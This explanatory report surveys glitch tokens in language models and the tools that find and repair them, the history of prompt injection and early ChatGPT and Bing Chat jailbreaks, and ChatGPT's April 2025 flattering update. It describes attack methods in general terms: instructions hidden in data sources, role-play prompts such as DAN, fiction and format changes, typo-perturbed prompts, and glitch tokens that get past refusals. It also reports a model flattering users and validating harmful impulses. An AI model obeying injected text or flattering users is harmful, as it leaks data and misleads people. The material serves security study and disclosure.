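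But the vocabulary and its source don't fully determine how many glitch tokens a model has. Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, and Command R four times as many as Command R+, although each pair shares a vocabulary. A larger model may learn more from a few examples, or it may have trained on more text, and the table can't distinguish between these explanations.

StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, has a public tokenizer dataset, so Land and Bartolo could trace tokens to exact files. Several tokens came from one Java file that repeated a very long variable name made of "Lorem ipsum" dummy text run together. Another file, which listed solutions to a word game by dialect, added Swiss German words to the vocabulary. A single document can create a token if it repeats a string often enough, so Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can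 add to the count of a token pair.

More than 1,400 emoji that Cohere had added by hand to the Command R vocabulary were unreachable and clearly untrained. The vocabulary also contained fragments of the English flag emoji followed by invisible characters. Land and Bartolo traced the fragments to an open-source program for extracting text from Wikipedia, which turned pictures of flags into emoji. The program's maintainers released a fix.

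### A trial on closed models

Land and Bartolo could not rank tokens in models whose weights were unavailable, so they took candidate tokens from other sources and tested them through the APIs. They asked each model to reformat a piece of Python code containing a list of "passwords" and to copy every password exactly. Each password contained a candidate token, often with a label in front. The label prevented a common false positive, since models tend to drop a space after a quotation mark even when the token is normal.

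OpenAI's vocabularies are public, and several open models share the one used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so researchers tested OpenAI's models on tokens that the open models had mishandled. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. After miscopying a string, some models couldn't tell the original from their own copy. GPT-4o has a different vocabulary with its own glitch tokens, including a rare Chinese character that seemed to make the model end its answer.

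Land and Bartolo had only Anthropic's Claude 2 tokenizer to work with, which the company had included in its software development kit. They searched it for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" in "iCandidateFaciNum". Some of these failed in Claude 2.1. None failed in the Claude 3 models, which fits a note in the kit that the old tokenizer wasn't accurate for them.

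The French company Mistral did not consistently document the tokenizers of its API models. Its "medium" model failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This supported the inference, drawn from a leaked early version, that Mistral had built the model on Llama 2. It is much the same reasoning janus had used to pair OpenAI's models. Mistral's "large" model sometimes answered with control markers that the company later confirmed were part of another Mistral model's tokenizer.

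Black-box access was enough to confirm suspected glitch tokens, and sometimes to identify related models, but it doesn't show which tokens to test. A brute-force search through the API, like Waligóra's, can test a whole vocabulary, but only after the developer has published it.

### Clusters, activations and entropy

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters, running each task five times at temperature 0. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. The three vocabularies that the seven models use have a combined 182,517 tokens, and the study found 7,895 glitch tokens among them.

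The definition is broad enough to include ordinary words. One example is "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 Turbo could repeat but misspelled with hyphens. Another is an offensive word that GPT-4 declined to repeat, a refusal that has nothing to do with the token's training.

Li and colleagues also counted how often their glitch tokens occur in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, and found that they made up more than 2% of all tokens on average. They took this as a sign that glitch tokens matter in practice. It also suggests that many of the tokens aren't rare, and so are probably not under-trained.

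They then built GlitchHunter, a search that relies on the tendency of glitch tokens to cluster. It works in rounds:

1. It links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding table.
2. A clustering algorithm called Leiden divides this network into tightly linked groups.
3. It tests 5% of the tokens in each group and drops the groups in which none of them fails.
4. It repeats the process on the remaining tokens until no more groups drop out.

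GlitchHunter took 73 minutes on average on eight open models, compared with about six hours for testing every token. Nearly every token it returned was a glitch token by the broad definition (99.44% precision), but it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens (63.20% recall).

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) detects glitch tokens using the values a model computes as it runs, rather than its embedding table. In Llama 2, these values differed most between normal and glitch tokens in the later layers, from about the nineteenth of 32. The tool prompts the model to repeat a random 10% of the vocabulary, records the internal values for those tokens, and trains a simple classifier to identify the ones it fails to repeat. It then runs the classifier on the rest of the vocabulary and prompts the model to repeat each token that the classifier flags.

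That last step guarantees the 100% precision that Zhang and colleagues report, because it discards any token the model can repeat. They also report 64.47% recall, and their abstract gives an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86. With perfect precision and that recall, the average F1 can't exceed 0.78, so one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation. On Zhang and colleagues' five models, GlitchHunter's recall was 26.52%, far below what its makers had measured on their own eight.

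Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, which the AAAI conference published in 2026, search for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. Their measure is entropy. If P(v) is the probability that the model gives to candidate *v* when it should repeat token *t*, then

H(t) = −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v)

If a model gives one of four candidates a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If it gives each 25%, the entropy is 1.39. GlitchMiner starts from one token, takes its 32 nearest neighbours and uses the slope of the entropy to estimate which will have the highest entropy. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one whose measured entropy is highest and repeats.

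The measure should work well for tokens that make a model uncertain, as the SERI-MATS fellows suspected many of theirs did. It is less suited to tokens that a model confidently mistakes for something else, as ChatGPT did when it repeatedly read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

Wu and colleagues compared three tools on ten models by counting the true glitch tokens among each tool's first 2,000 suggestions. GlitchMiner averaged 980, Land and Bartolo's ranking 886 and GlitchHunter 93. The measure is a poor fit for GlitchHunter, which returns an unranked group of tokens. About four-fifths of GlitchMiner's lead over Land and Bartolo's ranking comes from three models, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. On the two Qwen models, the results of these two methods are within 3% of each other. Land and Bartolo's ranking also takes much less compute, because it doesn't run the model until the final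 check.

### Four counts for one model

Every one of these studies includes the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Their counts of its bad tokens are very different:

| Study | What counts as a bad token | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% under all three prompts; 639 tokens tested | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | Model fails to repeat it under all three prompts; 2,000 tokens tested | 532 |
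| Li and colleagues | Model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters; all tokens tested | about 2,300 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Model fails to repeat it under one prompt; all tokens tested | 6,425 |

The figure for Li and colleagues follows from their published recall. Land and Bartolo tested the base model and the others tested the chat version, but the difference between 20 and 6,425 is too large for the choice of model version to be the main reason.

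It is also odd that Zhang and colleagues found nearly three times as many glitch tokens as Li and colleagues, because they tested only repetition, while a token could fail Li and colleagues' test in three ways. The prompts probably explain the difference. Li and colleagues showed the model worked examples of correct repetition, while Zhang and colleagues only asked it to "repeat the token" and required an exact copy. A small chat model may well add a space, or treat a stray bracket as punctuation, without having any trouble with the token itself.

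These counts measure different things. Land and Bartolo look for tokens that were rare or absent in training, using the weights as evidence and the prompts as confirmation. Li, Zhang, Wu and their colleagues define glitch tokens by behaviour, whatever the cause. Rumbelow and Watkins had started from a third property, an odd position in the embedding table. The percentage of a vocabulary reported as glitch tokens means little unless the test that produced it is given.

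The limited overlap between related models also suggests that the broad tests flag more than under-trained tokens. In the test by Li and colleagues, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models share only 1,070 glitch tokens, about a third of the combined list, although Meta trained both on the same data. A token missing from that data should cause trouble in both models, so many of the unshared tokens probably reflect errors specific to one model.

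### Safety effects and disclosure

Developers use ordinary text to train a model to refuse harmful requests, so the model may not refuse when an input is far from anything it has seen. Land and Bartolo raise this as a possibility. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Tang, Qi and colleagues report that glitch tokens readily get past safety training, and that the effect transfers between model families, between tokenizers, and to commercial products and moderation systems. The rate of unsafe answers averaged 96.36% across the models they evaluated and fell to 2.87% after a repair.

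Under-training does not easily explain why the strings transfer between tokenizers. A different tokenizer usually splits the same string into ordinary tokens, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" stopped causing anomalies when that happened. Shared tokens could explain some of the transfer, since the Qwen and Llama 3 vocabularies both contain much of OpenAI's. In models with unrelated vocabularies, the strings may disrupt refusals because they are unusual text, as other nonsense can.

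The 96% rate is for deliberate attacks, and accidental exposure seems to be much less dangerous. A later paper, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. How much the tokens contributed to that rate depends on how often the same models give unsafe answers to the same requests without them.

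Tang and his co-authors disclosed the findings of the USENIX paper to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues had also reported theirs to the developers of the models they tested. The main companies had therefore received a formal report describing glitch tokens as a security fault by August 2026 at the latest, three and a half years after the fellows' first post.

### Repairing the tokens

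GlitchEdit, the repair method in the USENIX paper, replaces a bad token's embedding with a blend of that embedding and those of up to ten normal neighbours. It requires no further training, but it changes the model's weights. GlitchProber does not change the weights. It adjusts the model's internal values each time a bad token appears, raising those that are nearly always active for normal tokens and reducing those that are never active for them. GlitchCleaner, which Yibo Fan, Jingru Li and Huan Li presented at AAAI in 2026, attaches a small trained add-on that switches on only for bad tokens.

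GlitchPatch, from October 2026, is designed for companies that have already tested a model for release and may not want to change it at all. It changes only the list of token numbers that goes into the model. Tang and colleagues also tried deleting the merges that create bad tokens, so that the tokenizer stops one step earlier. But the tokenizer needs some of those tokens to build normal ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a bad token, but it is also a step towards the normal token "Infrastructure". Deleting such merges fixed 41% of the bad tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, which raised the share of failing tokens from 11.86% to 12.74%.

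GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer as it is and swaps the bad token's number for a sequence of normal tokens that spell the same text. It finds the sequence in advance. For each bad token, it takes up to eight promising sequences, tries them in twelve test questions and gives each a score:

U = (questions fixed) / 12 − 2 × (questions broken) / (questions passed before) − 0.02 × (extra tokens) / 8

If the model originally passed four of the twelve questions, a sequence with two extra tokens that fixes seven questions but breaks one scores 0.58 − 0.50 − 0.005, or about 0.08. A sequence of the same length that fixes six and breaks none scores about 0.50, so GlitchPatch ranks it higher. The highest-scoring sequence must pass separate checks before it becomes a rule.

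The GlitchPatch paper compares the four repairs on ten open models with about 1.58 million normal tokens between them:

| Repair | What it changes | Bad tokens fixed (average) | Normal tokens broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Internal values, during each run | 24.63% | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | The bad token's embedding | 58.39% | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained component | 70.73% | 713 |
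| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.10% | 0 |

The zero follows from the design of GlitchPatch, which never changes the number of a normal token. The other figures come from the makers of two of the four tools, who had to adapt the other two to new models. Zhang and colleagues had measured a repair rate of 50.06% for GlitchProber on their five models, twice the rate in the table.

The 85% figure also somewhat overstates how well GlitchPatch works. Two of the three tasks are spelling a token and counting its characters, which are easier for any model when the word is split into smaller pieces. On tasks closer to real use, such as answering questions about a named thing or completing code, accuracy on affected inputs rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. This was the best result of the four repairs, but about a third of the answers were still wrong.

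The rules apply to one version of one model, so the developer has to rebuild them after every update. Rebuilding takes up to about two hours on eight specialised processors. People who can only send text to an API can't use the rules, because the swap happens after tokenization.

### How common such tokens are in 2026

The same paper has the most recent counts. Its broad test is close to that of Li and colleagues, and it also gives the number of tokens that fail on repetition alone:

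| Model | Vocabulary | Fail repetition | Fail any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (2026) | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B (2026) | 262,144 | 9.0% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 128,256 | 9.1% | 17.2% |

These percentages are far above Land and Bartolo's 0.1–1%, but they don't show that glitch tokens have become more common. Llama 3.1 8B fails to repeat 11,733 tokens in this test, about 21 times the 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Most of the difference must come from the tests, since the GlitchPatch paper also includes the fragments of characters that Land and Bartolo set aside, and requires an exact copy.

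Most of the failures are also partial. GlitchPatch can't score a token that fails all twelve of its test questions, so it leaves that token unrepaired. In Qwen3.8-27B, even at its most permissive setting, it has no rule for about 5.2% of the 29,451 bad tokens. About 5.0% of the bad tokens have no rule because no sequence of normal tokens spells the same text, so fewer than a hundred could have had a replacement but failed every question. Some questions are easy to pass by luck, such as whether a word's length lies in a given range, so more tokens may be severely damaged, but they are still likely to be a small part of the 11.9%.

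No comparable count exists for closed models. The GlitchPatch paper cites a bug report on OpenAI's forum about endless repetition and a LessWrong post titled "Opus 5 glitch text" as evidence that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Endless repetition can have other causes, so the bug report is weak evidence of a glitch token.

Whether any developer screens its vocabulary before release is still unknown. Land and Bartolo recommend training a small test model early and checking it for under-trained tokens while the vocabulary can still be changed. The documented corrections, such as the Gemma team's fix, came after release. 01.AI, the Chinese company behind the Yi models, responded to a similar fault by advising users to avoid one version of its tokenizer. The 2026 models in the table still contain tokens they can't repeat, so their developers either did not screen fully or judged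 the remaining tokens harmless. Cohere released Command R with its unreachable emoji even though both people who wrote the test worked there.

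## Prompt injection and the first ChatGPT jailbreaks, 2022 and 2023

A prompt injection is text in an application's input that the model follows in place of the application's own instructions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Injections threaten applications and the people who rely on them, while a jailbreak usually happens inside the user's own conversation. Both consist of ordinary sentences, so they can't be found by checking a model's vocabulary one entry at a time, as glitch tokens can. In 2022 and 2023, people found them mostly by typing prompts and reading the answers.

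### Prompt injection in GPT-3 applications

In 2022 a programmer building on GPT-3 typically wrote an instruction, such as "Translate the following text into French," and had a program add the user's text after it. The model received both as one sequence of tokens, with nothing that reliably marked where the programmer's words ended and the user's began. If the user's text was itself an instruction, such as to skip the translation and print some other phrase, the model often followed it.

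The earliest dated account comes from the security firm Preamble. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the firm wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 that text-classification tasks on GPT-3's Davinci-002 model were vulnerable to prompt injection, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble says it sent more examples on 4 May and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May. It published this history on 22 September 2022.

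Preamble sells AI security and benefits from the credit, but its account is fairly strong evidence that a report reached OpenAI, because it reproduces the first e-mail and gives dates that OpenAI could have disputed. The account does not show how OpenAI's staff judged the report.

The public learned of the problem from Riley Goodside, a data scientist who posted examples on Twitter in September 2022. The Decoder dates his post to 12 September, while the programmer Willison, writing on the 12th, puts it a day earlier, probably because of time zones. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", which stuck. Preamble had called the attack "command injection", according to Wikipedia. The Decoder credited Goodside with noticing the problem first, which fit the public record until Preamble released its e-mails.

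Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a carelessly written program pastes a user's text into a database command, and the text contains a command of its own. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database software treats the text only as data. Willison hoped for something similar in GPT-3's API. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model, text-davinci-edit-001, with separate fields for the instruction and the input. Text in the input field could still take over the model, which evidently did not keep the two fields separate.

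Other defences failed as quickly:

- Goodside added a warning to the instruction that the text might contain tricks. The model obeyed the trick anyway.
- He then suggested putting the user's text in quotation marks in a strict data format. Brian Mastenbrook found an input that got round this too.
- Several people proposed a second model to check for injections. Marco Buono showed that the injected text could also address the checker, which then reported that nothing was wrong.

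On 16 September 2022, Simon Willison, who had named prompt injection, wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he did not know how to prevent it reliably. In April 2023 he added to his first post on the problem that separate channels for instructions and data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the existing design of language models.

The first well-known case of prompt injection outside a test came on 15 September 2022, when a recruitment company released a Twitter bot, remoteli.io, that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People soon got it to repeat nonsense and threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. When people asked for its initial instructions, it replied that it should respond with a positive attitude towards remote work "in the 'we' form".

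#### How often the attacks worked

Screenshots show that an attack can work, but not how often. Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen ran tests in 2022 with software that Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro released that year, and reported them in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025). They combined 35 application prompts with fixed attack texts. Some texts attempted goal hijacking, which tries to make the model print a chosen phrase, and others attempted prompt leaking, which tries to make it print the application's instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the output was close enough, letter by letter, to the target text.

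| Model | Goal hijacking succeeded | Prompt leaking succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 26% | 2.86% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3 Davinci (largest) | 24.28% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 7.85% | 4.28% |
| OPT (Meta) | 45.71% | 2.86% |
| T-5 (Google) | 8.57% | 2.86% |

Sandoval and his co-authors conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, and write that Davinci appears four times as vulnerable as Ada. Their figures don't support this, since Ada did slightly worse than Davinci. The comparison with GPT-2 better fits their other explanation, that a model has to be good at following instructions before an injected instruction can mislead it.

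The rates in the table, including the low ones for prompt leaking, are better read as a minimum for what a patient attacker could do, because the software sent fixed texts and a person can reword a failed attempt. Willison had got GPT-3 to print a translation prompt he had written himself, and Twitter users had got an answer out of remoteli.io.

Sandoval and colleagues also tested a defence. They put tags around the user's text and further trained the three smaller GPT-3 models on examples in which the right answer ignored any instruction between the tags. Goal hijacking fell to 0% in all three. But the training examples contained attacks much like those in the test, and the researchers acknowledge that later research found limits to this kind of defence. Several people had come up with the idea separately. In *5 Years of Defending AI*, the firm Preamble says it proposed dividing tokens into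 trusted and untrusted in its early work on the problem.

### Jailbreaks in ChatGPT's first weeks

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it wrote in the launch post that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that its filter for warning about or blocking unsafe content would miss some cases. OpenAI also asked users for feedback.

Users began collecting such cases almost at once. By 4 December, Willison had written a post about a game of getting ChatGPT to suggest crimes. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attacked language models that winter, notes that public reports of failures appeared within hours of each big company's release of a new model.

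The journal version of the study, *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), sorts what the interviewees did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. The main patterns, in general terms, are these:

| Pattern | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Role-play | Gives the model a character to play, or claims a position of authority |
| Fiction and change of genre | Asks for the content as a poem, a game or a forum post |
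| Imaginary settings | Describes a world, or a pretend computer, where the usual rules don't apply |
| Change of format | Puts the request into program code, a table or an encoding |
| Persuasion | Starts with something harmless and asks for a little more each time |
| Repetition | Asks again, or starts a new conversation, until an answer gets through |

One interviewee could not get instructions for raising the dead until they asked for a poem. Another wanted a plan for turning the world into paper clips and began by asking how to own more paper clips. These approaches probably worked for the reason Land and Bartolo suggested for glitch tokens, since ChatGPT could still write the content but a poem or a story looked unlike the plainly worded requests it had learned to refuse.

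Repeating a refused request could work because ChatGPT's answers were partly random. A request refused nine times might succeed on the tenth attempt. One interviewee complained that people who got 12 toxic answers from 100 attempts would call the model 12% toxic, although the figure applied only to that one prompt.

The best-known role-play prompt was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". It told ChatGPT to play a character of that name who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. In some versions, the character lost points for each refusal. Reddit users copied and altered the prompt throughout 2023. The earliest copy found in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of jailbreak prompts shared online, dates from 8 January 2023. The survey also includes variants from about a month later on other Reddit forums and on Discord, a chat service.

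That date is when DAN entered one collection, and it had probably been circulating for some weeks by then. The survey has fewer than ten jailbreak prompts from December 2022, its material from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit begins in February 2023, and it covers Twitter only through a small set of prompts taken from images.

### Bing Chat's hidden instructions

In February 2023 Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Within days Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got it to print its system prompt, which included the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, and an instruction not to reveal the prompt's contents. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained much the same text by posing as a developer.

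A leaked prompt needs checking, because a model asked for its instructions can make some up. Willison could check his own leak, since he had written the prompt. One interviewee in *Summon a demon and bind it* wrote a system prompt containing a secret and then tried to extract it. Nobody outside the recruitment company could be sure that remoteli.io's answer was accurate. In Bing's case, two people using different methods got matching instructions, which was good evidence that they were genuine, and Microsoft then confirmed it.

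### What the developers had on record

Setting the public discoveries beside what OpenAI and Microsoft already knew gives a mixed result:

| Failure | First public examples | What the developer already had |
|---|---|---|
| User text overrides a GPT-3 application's instructions | September 2022 | Preamble's private report of May 2022 |
| ChatGPT answers harmful requests | December 2022 | The warning in the launch post |
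| Role-play, fiction and changes of format defeat refusals | December 2022 to January 2023 | Nothing specific in the launch post |
| Bing Chat reveals its instructions | February 2023 | A rule in those instructions against revealing them |

Prompt injection became publicly known in September 2022, but OpenAI already knew about it if anyone there had read the e-mails in which Preamble reported it four months earlier. Goodside's examples still worked in September. The general fact that ChatGPT could produce harmful answers was also already known, because OpenAI had announced it. Microsoft clearly expected people to ask for Bing Chat's instructions, because it wrote a rule against revealing them, but it did not expect the rule to fail so easily.

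Of the public's discoveries, the specific jailbreak patterns are the most likely to have been new to the developers. OpenAI warned in the launch post that a small change of wording could change an answer, but this warning was about questions the model claimed not to know the answer to, not requests it refused. Inie and her co-authors report that a few users' collections of jailbreaks became a resource for the developers, who urgently needed people to find such gaps. The collections would have been of little use to a company that already had a full set of these prompts. Still, private testers may have found jailbreaks that used role-play or fiction before the public did.

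OpenAI's own record became more detailed with GPT-4. The system card, a safety report that OpenAI published with the model in March 2023, describes tests by more than 50 outside experts whom it began recruiting in August 2022, and reports that jailbreaks still worked. Some of these testers, working as part of the internal team, may have seen the same failures in GPT-4 before ChatGPT's users saw them in December 2022. Users had been publishing jailbreaks for more than three months by the time OpenAI documented them at length.

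### The people who wrote the prompts

Inie and her co-authors interviewed 28 people by video in December 2022 and January 2023, for about an hour each. They started with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. Eight interviewees had doctorates. The group's jobs ranged from research scientist to inventory manager at a cannabis farm. Their employers included Microsoft and Google, so not everyone was an amateur, but most attacked models in their own time.

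Their main motives were curiosity and fun. Many also worried about what could go wrong and wanted others to understand how easily the safeguards broke. Some hoped for attention or a job. One asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of Chaucer and reached 100,000 people with the result. None said they intended harm, but a study that recruits people who share their methods openly is unlikely to find many who do.

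The interviewees rarely planned their attacks. Most of the non-professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each one. They worked by intuition, borrowed prompts from one another and kept poor records. One described a jumble of notes, and much of the shared knowledge existed only as screenshots. These habits make it hard to tell who found a pattern first. Some interviewees declined credit for examples that they had only collected, which suggests that the person best known for a jailbreak may not have invented it.

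Professional testers were not far ahead of amateurs. One interviewee whose employer paid them to attack models said their team had begun with an academic framework, then started over and done "what literally every Twitter user has been doing". The list of techniques also includes a glitch token, the " davidjl" string that GPT-4 could not repeat.

Shen and colleagues studied a broader and less expert group. They collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, and identified 1,405 (9.3%) as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, and 28 kept producing them for more than 100 days. The most active account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and adapted them to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

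The two studies are fairly consistent. One interviewee thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and the survey also found a small core and many occasional contributors. But a one-time account in the survey may belong to someone who copied a prompt or who has several accounts. Some prompt writers on Discord asked others not to spread their prompts because they feared the developer would notice. This is the opposite of the openness that Inie and her co-authors describe, and both studies may under-represent the most effective prompts.

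### How long the prompts lasted

Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families. More than 90% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families lasted 42 days on average from first to last posting. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average and appeared in about seven sources each. The original DAN family ran from 8 January to 11 October 2023.

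A family's lifetime measures how long people kept posting it, not how long it worked. To measure that, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 large families and put 390 questions to each model with every prompt, five times over, which makes 107,250 samples. The questions came from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They ran the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT:

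| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak (average) | Answered with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column shows that many of the questions were not dangerous. Without a jailbreak, the March version answered 97% of those about political lobbying and 80% of those about financial advice. For illegal activity, it answered 5% without a jailbreak, 52% with an average one and 100% with the best. Averages over the whole set therefore understate how much the jailbreaks raised the answer rate for dangerous requests.

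In November, jailbreak prompts became less effective than direct requests. The new version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. The safeguard depended heavily on wording. When the researchers put typing errors into 10% of the words and allowed several attempts, the success rate of the best prompt rose from 47.7% to 85.7%.

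These results don't fit well with the interviews, in which people reported that attacks stopped working from week to week. This may be partly because they used the chat page in its first two months, when OpenAI could change the model or its filters at any time, whereas the survey tested fixed versions through the API. Shen and colleagues suggest that the original DAN family died out in October because companies such as OpenAI made repairs. But the prompts had worked as well on the June version as on the March one, and their success fell sharply only with the version released on 6 November. Either the chat page changed earlier than the API or people had moved on to other prompts.

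One interviewee wondered whether prompt injection might have lasted only from early to late 2022, because the usual wording had failed against an Anthropic model. The guess was wrong, since later models still had the underlying weakness even though that wording soon became outdated.

### How developers responded

Developers first learned of this work by reading what people shared. Inie and her co-authors think many of the techniques they recorded stopped working partly because people shared them so openly. A formal report did not necessarily get more attention. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but by the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged them. OpenAI's safeguard of November 2023 may still owe something to public collections of jailbreaks, although it could as easily have come from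 the company's own records of attempts.

In April 2023 OpenAI began paying outsiders to report security faults through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes. The rules excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content of a model's answers, on the grounds that engineers couldn't fix these one by one like separate bugs. The typing errors that got round the November safeguard give this reasoning some support. But the exclusion meant that ChatGPT's users earned nothing for their most common kind of discovery and had to report it through an ordinary feedback form.

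The exclusion follows a distinction that Willison also makes. In the RedMonk interview *Simon Willison on Industry's Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, he separates moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, from security, which stops an attacker from using the model to leak private data or set off harmful actions. He thinks people often confuse the two. A rule written to keep out embarrassing answers can also make injections harder to report, because they too reach the model as prompts.

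People also jailbroke models in public contests. HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition in 2023, had ten levels with increasingly strict defences and produced a large collection of attacks. Inie and her co-authors question how much can be learned from it about ordinary attackers, since the goal was nearly always to make the model print one fixed phrase. In August 2023, more than two thousand people attacked models from several companies, including OpenAI, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas.

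The following month, OpenAI invited experts to apply to a standing network of testers. A person who had been publishing jailbreaks as an outsider could then join the internal team, with earlier access but less freedom to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have since also paid for certain jailbreaks through special programmes, mainly attacks that work across many dangerous questions, such as those about biological weapons.

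Prompt injection has become more serious because applications now do more. Preamble points out that the models of 2022 were largely cut off from other systems, so an injection could do little damage. A more recent report by the security firm PromptArmor, *openai api logs unpatched data exfiltration*, describes an attack on a developer who uses OpenAI's platform. An attacker hides instructions in a data source that the developer's application reads. When a user asks the application a question, the model reads the instructions and produces an answer containing a hidden route for sending data out, although neither the user nor the developer has typed anything unusual. The data leaves when someone opens the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer.

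PromptArmor also reported that instructions hidden in an imported sheet could make OpenAI's ChatGPT extension for Google Sheets run an attacker's program. The firm says it followed up several times and received only an automated reply.

A case from July 2026 ended better for the person who reported it. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), an independent researcher's account on Bugcrowd, describes a prompt injection in ChatGPT that exposed what appeared to be other users' personal and medical information. Bugcrowd reopened Uzonyi's submissions, gave them its highest priority and paid him $2,000, and it lists the fault as fixed. Part of the difficulty was that text resembling a stranger's medical record may be real or invented by the model, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. Uzonyi calls this the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem". Microsoft could settle the same question about Bing Chat's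 instructions by confirming them, but a company has more reason to hesitate when the text is private data.

Reports can also be rejected before the developer sees them. Bugcrowd's reviewers closed PromptArmor's report on the log viewer as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups, and OpenAI never saw the submission. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the fault and started work on a fix.

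## Changes of tone in ChatGPT that users noticed, 2025 and 2026

Jailbreaks and injections are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, whereas a change of tone reaches everyone who uses the product. OpenAI has published accounts of two such changes in ChatGPT. In April 2025 an update made the model flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. From November 2025 ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, and more than five months passed before OpenAI told the public why. Both faults came from training, unlike the blocked names and serving faults found in commercial chatbots.

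### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had run in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI regularly replaced it with an updated version under the same name. The company calls the fault in the April version sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the term covers models that pursue human approval by exploiting quirks in the people who judge their answers, for instance by flattering them, rather than by giving better answers. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

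| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched early usage and feedback; late on Sunday, changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users |
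| Friday 2 May | Published its longer explanation |

Users supplied examples during those few days. In the opening post of *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case that Bloomberg reported, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

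There were enough such examples to make a change in behaviour likely, but they couldn't show how much more often the model flattered people than the previous version had. OpenAI has not published a figure. It hadn't announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, so users had to work out for themselves that the model had changed. OpenAI admits that its release notes contained too little information.

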